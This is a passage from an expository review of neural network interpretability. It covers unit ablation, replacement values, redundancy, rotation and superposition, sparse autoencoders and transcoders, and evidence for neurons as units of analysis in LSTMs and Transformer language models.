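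Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained to memorize random labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Depending heavily on single units can therefore be a sign of poor generalization. They warned that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had not tested selectivity for features other than classes.

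In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test and also measured accuracy for each class. In a network that recognized 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such losses have little effect on overall accuracy because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

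More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. With so many classes, the largest drop could be substantial by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. Removing these directions caused smaller maximum drops than removing single units. Selectivity predicted the damage to a unit's worst-affected class but not greater damage overall, which is consistent with what Morcos and colleagues had found.

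### Units for particular labels in an LSTM

*What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (Xin, Lin and Yu, 2019) applied this approach to an LSTM that marks names in news text. The network gives each word one of nine labels. Eight of them mark the first word or a later word of a name, with separate pairs for people, locations, organizations and miscellaneous names. The ninth marks words outside names. The network has a single layer of 50 units, which processes text from left to right and feeds directly into the final layer. Its F1 score was 86.4 out of 100 on the development data.

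Xin and colleagues measured how much each unit i favours each label j:

```
contribution(i, j) = W_ij × h_i

sensitivity(i, j)  = mean contribution where the network predicts label j
                     − mean contribution at all other words
```

Unit 10 had a sensitivity of 1.05 for the first word of a miscellaneous name and at most 0.18 for any other label. Unit 17 responded both to the first word of a location (1.17) and to later words of miscellaneous names (1.29), while unit 7's sensitivity was at most 0.10 for any label. Because a contribution is one term in a label's score, the direct effect of removing a contribution of 1.05 is to divide the label's odds against a label that the unit doesn't affect by e^1.05, or about 2.9.

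The researchers then zeroed up to half of the units and measured accuracy on separate test data, starting with the units most sensitive to one of four labels. Accuracy on that label fell much faster than on the others, while overall accuracy changed little. Unit 38 ranked in the top ten for both the first word of a location and later words of an organization, and removing it reduced accuracy on both labels. Polysemantic units like this one can therefore make an ablation look less specific to one label.

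Xin and colleagues also report that removing an arbitrary unit has little effect on overall accuracy. This is a weak comparison because most words in news text are not part of a name, so a tagger could miss every person and still label most words correctly. Their plots compare the effects on different labels but don't compare specialized units with random ones. Even so, general damage to the network would not explain why removing a unit reduces performance on one label so much more than on the others.

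This is good evidence that LSTMs can have units specialized for particular outputs. But the design makes such a result more likely than it would be in a translation model, because the ranking is based on the same weights the network uses to choose the label. In an encoder-decoder, an encoder unit affects the output only through attention and the decoder, so its weight in a separately trained probe may not match its influence on the output.

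### What to put in a unit's place

Most of these studies removed a unit by setting it to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. An activation is the sum of its average over many inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zeroing removes both parts, while replacing the activation with its average removes only the deviation.

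Zeroing a neuron can give a very different result from setting it to its average activation. When Yavuz zeroed certain neurons on questions about capital cities, the model's preference for the correct answer clearly weakened. Setting the same neurons to their averages had almost no effect on that preference. Their activations had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed from their averages by only 0.12, so zeroing changed them about twenty times as much.

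The average can also be unnatural. If a unit is 0.8 at plural subjects and −0.8 at singular ones, its average may be close to zero, a value it never takes. Copying the activation from another sentence ensures that the value is one the unit does take, but it may be the value for a singular subject when the subject is plural. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the insertion of false or contradictory information.

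One method reduces spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. In tests on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, a language model, the best constant for the median component did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average output, and 18% as much as an output from a random other input. The best constant also removes all information about the current input, so the extra damage from the other replacements must come from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing.

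Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's output with its average did more damage than setting it to zero in their image networks. The units in those networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is probably a common value for them. In an LSTM, how common zero is depends on the unit. Zero is in the middle of the hidden state's range, but a unit that is usually near 0.8 or −0.8 may rarely be close to it.

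### When other units hide the effect

Ablating a unit may have little effect because other units carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites this redundancy as a reason to distrust single-unit ablation. In one set of experiments, ablating units one at a time gave no evidence that selectivity was useful, but ablating many together did. Ablating groups of units, as Lakretz and colleagues did with their ten short-range units, is therefore a useful follow-up.

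*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that removing features that respond to particular names had a specific but small effect on a language model. An additional network had extracted these features from the model's activations. Removing one feature weakened the model's preference for the name that feature responds to and hardly affected other names. But with 15 features removed together, the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts.

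When a component is removed, other parts of the network can also appear to compensate for it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that often these parts were already opposing the component, and removing it ends their opposition. For example, if one unit adds 5 to the score of the correct answer and a later unit responds to it by subtracting 2, the net effect is 3. Removing the first unit also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 even though the unit contributed 5.

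In a study of four language models that judged statements true or false, researchers changed the activations of the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict. They moved these activations in steps from the value for a true statement to the value for its false counterpart, or the reverse. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the responses at steps in between. Deleting the main neurons outright could not have distinguished this gradual response from a backup that switches on only after a failure.

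Ablating a unit after training also can't show whether the network needed to develop that unit. Researchers can test this by penalizing selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that class selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data.

### Separating specific from general damage

A drop in performance may also only mean that the intervention disrupted the network. The usual control is to remove the same number of random units, but these may be less active than the selected ones. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which studies models that assess cognitive impairment from speech, therefore uses two controls. For each selected set, it draws 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. For the sets with the largest effects, it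 draws another 20 that also match how often and how strongly the selected neurons are active. The second control would have helped Bau and colleagues, since removing their top 50 translation units may have done more damage partly because those units had larger activations.

Another check is whether changing the units also affects unrelated tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six language models. They replaced these neurons' activations with values from a slightly altered input that had a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, such as language or physical reasoning, but by only 2.5% on tasks of other kinds. The results were similar when they used zeros or averages as the replacement values.

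### Neurons for programming languages

Recent work often combines several of these checks. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) looked for neurons specialized for five programming languages. They first used an existing method that selects neurons by how often they are active in each language. They then developed a score that multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the loss gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the activation would affect the model's error. The table shows how zeroing the neurons selected by each method changed Llama-3.1-8B's success at writing programs in the corresponding language, relative to its original score.

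| Language | Chosen by activation | Chosen by activation and gradient | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | −3.6% | −85.9% | −34.6% |
| Java | +4.3% | −44.4% | +3.7% |
| Python | −7.7% | −82.9% | −18.4% |
| Go | −2.6% | −87.7% | −5.3% |
| JavaScript | +15.2% | −43.3% | −1.5% |

The random sets were the same size as the gradient-based ones. The activation-based sets differed in size, but this does not explain their weak effects. For Go, the activation-based set had 1,260 neurons and the gradient-based set only 315.

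The gradient method's success is partly expected, because multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient estimates the effect of zeroing it. The effects on other languages are more informative. Zeroing the Go neurons lowered the Python score by only 3.9%, so they are fairly specific to Go. Zeroing the Python neurons lowered the JavaScript score by 77.6%, so they seem to support both languages. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, zeroing the Python neurons had almost no effect on JavaScript.

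A similar study of human languages, *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026), shows why each set of neurons needs its own control. Le and Li selected neurons in LLaMA2-7B by their estimated contribution to the output. Zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2% to 22.3%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 36.0%. But zeroing the Chinese set lowered accuracy on a Chinese test from 34.7% to 33.1%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it further, to 31.7%. The Chinese result contradicts Le and Li's claim that their method beat the random control throughout.

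## Whether a single unit is the right thing to interpret

Interventions can show that a network uses a particular unit, but the researcher has to choose the unit first, and the network may not store its information in single units. It could represent a noun's grammatical role with one unit or with a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many units. SVCCA compares directions of this kind. The equations of an LSTM encoder-decoder give some reason to expect either.

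### Rotating the hidden states

Suppose one multiplies the hidden states of the decoder and the encoder by the same rotation matrix R. For any rotation, RᵀR is the identity matrix, so the attention score does not change:

```
(R h_dec) · (R h_enc) = h_decᵀ Rᵀ R h_enc = h_dec · h_enc
```

The context vector rotates too, but the next layer can compensate if its weights change from W to WRᵀ. Here is an invented example with two units and a rotation of 45 degrees, which turns the values a and b into (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2:

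| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated | Score, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.50 | 0 | | 0.35 | 0.35 | |
| "police" | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "arrest" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "suspect" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Before the rotation, unit 1 distinguishes the subject from the object and unit 2 marks nouns. Afterwards, unit 1 responds only to the subject and unit 2 only to the object. A catalogue like Lopyrev's would describe the two versions differently, although their attention weights are identical. Most angles produce units that are harder to describe. After a rotation of about 53 degrees, units 1 and 2 are −0.7 and −0.1 at "police" and −0.1 and 0.7 at "suspect", so both respond to both nouns. Dot-product attention alone therefore gives no reason to expect single units to have distinct meanings.

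The LSTM's gates give a reason to interpret single units, because they act on each unit separately. Suppose one unit's cell value is 0.8 for the role, another's is 0.3 for the noun signal, and the network has to keep the first and discard the second. Forget gates of 1 and 0 are enough. If the two signals are instead rotated by 45 degrees across the same units, the cell values are 0.35 and 0.78, and both have to become 0.57. The first forget gate would have to be 1.6, but no gate can exceed 1. The network would have to add the missing amount, which depends on both stored values, through the input gate.

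The tanh function also breaks the rotational symmetry. If two hidden units are both close to 1, rotating that state by 45 degrees gives values of about 0 and 1.41, but an LSTM's hidden unit cannot exceed 1.

The conclusions here about subject and object units are inferred from these equations, not measured. The gates favour single units most when a network has to keep one piece of information while discarding others, as the agreement network did when it had to keep the subject's plural number past "car". In a model with attention, the decoder can look back at the noun, so the gates give the network less reason to concentrate the role in one unit. The limit on how far one unit can shift attention even favours spreading the role over several, and Lopyrev found three units with the same description.

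One could test whether single units are the right thing to interpret by applying random rotations to the recorded activations. If the original units separated subjects from objects much better than any rotated unit did, that would suggest the network tends to encode this distinction in single units.

Solinsky and Pakhomov make the rotation argument for neural networks in general. They add that nonlinear functions lead networks to concentrate meaning in single units only to some extent, so some units still have mixed meanings.

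### More features than units

Solinsky and Pakhomov cite polysemantic units from earlier work on an image classifier. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Several entries in Lopyrev's catalogue are similarly mixed.

If rotation were the only cause, reversing it would give each feature (a property of the input that the network represents) its own unit. But a network may also represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes superposition as an efficient use of limited parameters that leaves individual neurons entangled.

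Two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network checks for a feature by multiplying the state by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a function that sets negative results to zero gives the right answer. If A and B are both present, each gets 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. If all three are present, they cancel and the state is zero. The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together. No rotation can give each feature its own unit, because there are three features and only two units.

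The LSTM models must have represented individual words in a similar way. Lopyrev's headline-generation model had a vocabulary of 40,000 words but only 600 units in each layer, so most units must have helped represent many words.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists ways to reduce superposition, each with a drawback. Making features occur together more often limits superposition, but the network then learns only the most important features. Adding units to each layer made toy models less polysemantic but required more computation. The survey also cites conflicting results on whether units with a single meaning help a model. One study found that making units less specialized improved performance, while another found that more capable models had more specialized units.

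### What a list of top words leaves out

Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 at the names of months and 0.6 at the names of currencies. If month names appear 300 times in the text, the 100 highest activations will all be at months, however many currency names appear, so the unit would look like a month detector.

Colouring a few sentences also shows the weaker activations, but only for the words in those sentences. If a unit's second meaning occurs once in 2,000 words, ten sentences of 25 words have about a 12% chance of including it.

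In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured this effect in the language model Gemma 3 4B. They compared its neurons with the features of a transcoder, an additional network trained to imitate an MLP block using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. An automated test measured how easily texts that activate one neuron or feature can be distinguished from texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range. A list of top words can therefore describe a neuron's strongest responses accurately but its overall behavior poorly.

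This matters for LSTMs too, because dot-product attention uses moderate activations as well as high ones. A unit whose activation is 0.9 on 10 words and 0.3 on 1,000 others may affect the output more often when its activation is 0.3.

Automatic descriptions have the same difficulty. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each neuron in GPT-2. The explanations for more than 1,000 neurons had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the neurons' actual behaviour, but the vast majority of explanations did not capture how the neuron behaved.

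One response is to give each neuron several descriptions. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected the texts that activate a neuron most and had a language model draft a broad explanation. They then split the explanation into single conditions, grouped similar conditions and revised each group's description over several rounds, using its correlation with the neuron's real activations as feedback. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the average correlation in every layer tested, such as from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of the Llama model.

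The number of meanings depends on how the method groups the conditions, so it is only a rough measure. Because the method starts from the strongest activations, it can still miss meanings that appear only at weaker ones.

### Sentiment as movement along a line

Another response is to stop looking at units one by one. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews to judge whether a review is positive or negative. They found the activations of individual units inscrutable and set out to interpret the entire hidden state.

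In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state. The researchers then looked for fixed points, states that barely change when the network receives no input. With F for the network's update, h* for a fixed point and Δh for a small distance from it:

```
h*    ≈ F(h*, 0)
Δh_t  ≈ J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t
```

The matrix J_rec describes how the network carries a small change forward, and J_inp describes the immediate effect of a word. The roughly 500 fixed points lay along a curve that was aligned with the weights that produce the final output. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The network in effect kept a running balance of positive and negative words.

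The second equation also shows how long a word affects the network. A word's effect faded over about 1,000 words along the slowest-fading direction and over about 100 along the next two. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of a review that long, the first word would keep about 84% of its effect along the slowest direction and 17% along the other two.

This description explains more of the network's behaviour than labelling one unit "positive words" would. It covers what each word does to the state, how long the effect lasts and how the state determines the verdict. Nearly all the networks worked the same way, whatever their type or training data, so the description does not depend on which units a particular network used. But a line could run along a single unit's axis, so finding a line does not by itself prove that the information is distributed across units.

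The account is also incomplete, because counting words ignores their order and cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". The linear equation's one-step predictions had an error of only about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. Word order may not matter much for this task, though. On the IMDB film reviews, a simple classifier that ignores it scored 88.5%, more than any of the four types of network.

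### Positions stored by size

Describing the whole state as a set of directions can fail too. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units, and even the smallest repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

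Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions in the hidden state. They then considered a set for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They tested both ideas by replacing the relevant part of the hidden state and checking whether the output changed as predicted. Neither idea worked in the smallest networks, so they tested a third, in which a symbol has the same direction at every position but a smaller magnitude at later ones. The table gives the share of successful interventions.

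| What the intervention assumes | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same directions at different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The third method resembles the way a decimal number stores digits. The number 3.72 can hold the digits 3, 7 and 2 because each is stored at a different scale. To read them in order, one takes the largest part, 3, subtracts it, and continues with 0.72. Similarly, the GRU outputs the symbol with the largest contribution to the state, receives that symbol as its next input, and removes that contribution from the state, so the next symbol's contribution becomes the largest.

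In such a network, no unit or direction holds the second symbol alone. Ordinary probes could not recover the whole sequence at once from the 64-unit networks, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time worked almost perfectly. A researcher who used only ordinary probes might have concluded that the information was missing.

The results for larger networks fit the argument about gates. With 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, and each unit kept what it held at that moment, so groups of single units stored particular positions. With 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. The bottom row also shows high success rates for large networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention works there because it can imitate gates that close one after another, so these rates do not show that large networks also store positions by size.

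The headline and translation models had 500 units or more per layer, but they also had to store far more than nine symbols, so it is hard to say which of these GRUs they resemble more. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can also store positions by size, but they tested only GRUs.

### Learned features and grammatical number

Many researchers now analyse features that they extract from a language model with a sparse autoencoder. This additional network turns a hidden state h into a much longer list z with only a few nonzero entries, then reconstructs the state from the list. Leaving out the constant terms:

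```
z  = TopK(W_e h)     keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero
h' = W_d z           reconstruct the hidden state
```

Training makes h' as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, and the corresponding column of W_d is its direction in the hidden state. There can be many more features than units, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition. One of the 34 million features in a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet was active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

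The method has its own problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists features that are never active, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed. Good reconstruction also does not prove that the features are meaningful. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders that reconstructed most of the variance in Pythia-70M's hidden states, but others they trained on a version of the model with random weights did about equally well.

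Their study shows what learned features can reveal about grammatical number. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of one noun, such as "The man that the dog bites" and its counterpart with "men". They first looked for features whose activations hardly overlapped between the singular and plural versions. Then they copied a feature's value from one version into the other and measured the model's preference for singular over plural verbs, using 367 verbs:

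```
strength = (preference after copying − original preference)
           / (preference in the other sentence − original preference)
```

A strength of 0 means that copying this one feature had no effect, and 1 means that it changed the preference as much as changing the noun itself. The table shows results for features in the models' word vectors, in sentences where a phrase such as "in the park" separates the subject from the verb. The strengths are for the feature that scored highest for turning plural into singular.

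| Model | Plural to singular | Singular to plural | Number features with a strength above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

All the features in the last column mark the plural. Across all the sentence types they tested this way, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one feature in the word vectors that marked the singular, in Llama. They conclude that the two larger models treat the singular as the default, as Pythia does. Removing the plural usually had a larger effect than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama.

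A grammatical property could have several learned features, at least in the smallest model. Pythia had different plural features for people, for concrete objects, and for words related to art, learning and religion. This is the reverse of a polysemantic unit, which combines several properties. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split what should have been one feature.

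The study also explains a type of agreement error. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister". Pythia copies the plural feature of "lawyers" to the words that follow, which interferes with predicting the singular verb. Removing that feature at the last word increased the preference for a singular verb. The Italian LSTMs also had trouble with the verb in this position.

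The method failed for the vectors that determine attention weights, the part of a Transformer closest to Lopyrev's attention units. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed learned features one at a time from the query vector, which corresponds to the decoder's state in the attention score. Removing a feature weakened the connection between subject and verb by more than half in about 11% of cases, compared with about 12% for removing a random direction.

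### The case for neurons

Other recent work defends neurons as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the output of an MLP block. A matrix multiplication produces this output, so its individual entries need not be meaningful. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the set of components needed to explain subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

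Researchers tested a selected set of neurons by replacing the activations of all other neurons with their averages and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also did the reverse, replacing only the selected neurons' activations. With a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. A similar number of sparse autoencoder features was needed, but using neurons required no additional training.

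This is the best empirical evidence for the symmetry argument, although it comes from a Transformer. An LSTM's hidden state is more like the activations inside an MLP block than the block's output, because the last step in computing it also acts on each unit separately. Single units should therefore be a sensible place to start in an LSTM.

Two hundred neurons is still far more than one unit per grammatical property, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete set is too large for a person to interpret easily. But they also found single neurons with clear effects. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing one neuron's activation could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases.

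Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with learned features in 13 transcoders for models of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with similar input and output weights. In the later layers of the Gemma models, these near-copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

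The near-copies were also the most reliable features. Between two transcoders that differed only in their random seeds, about 9,800 of 32,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and about 7,600 of these were near-copies of neurons. In transcoders with a million features, only 22,000 had a close match, and slightly under half of those were near-copies. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the near-copies involved in addition lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

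Some of the near-copies resemble the line-length unit that Karpathy and colleagues found in 2015. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight features in Gemma 3 4B, each most active at a certain distance from the start of a line. Seven of them closely followed the activation of a single neuron.

A near-copy was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron. This fits the sorting test results, since a feature that copies only a neuron's strongest activations would leave out many of the neuron's other meanings.

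*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) reports similar but weaker evidence from TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Some of TabPFN's neurons were moderately selective for single concepts, and finding them required no additional network.

Neurons did clearly worse on very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best identified each one. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase. This was true of almost none of the chosen neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons instead of one neuron for the colour. The transcoder had features for "red", each combining two to four neurons.
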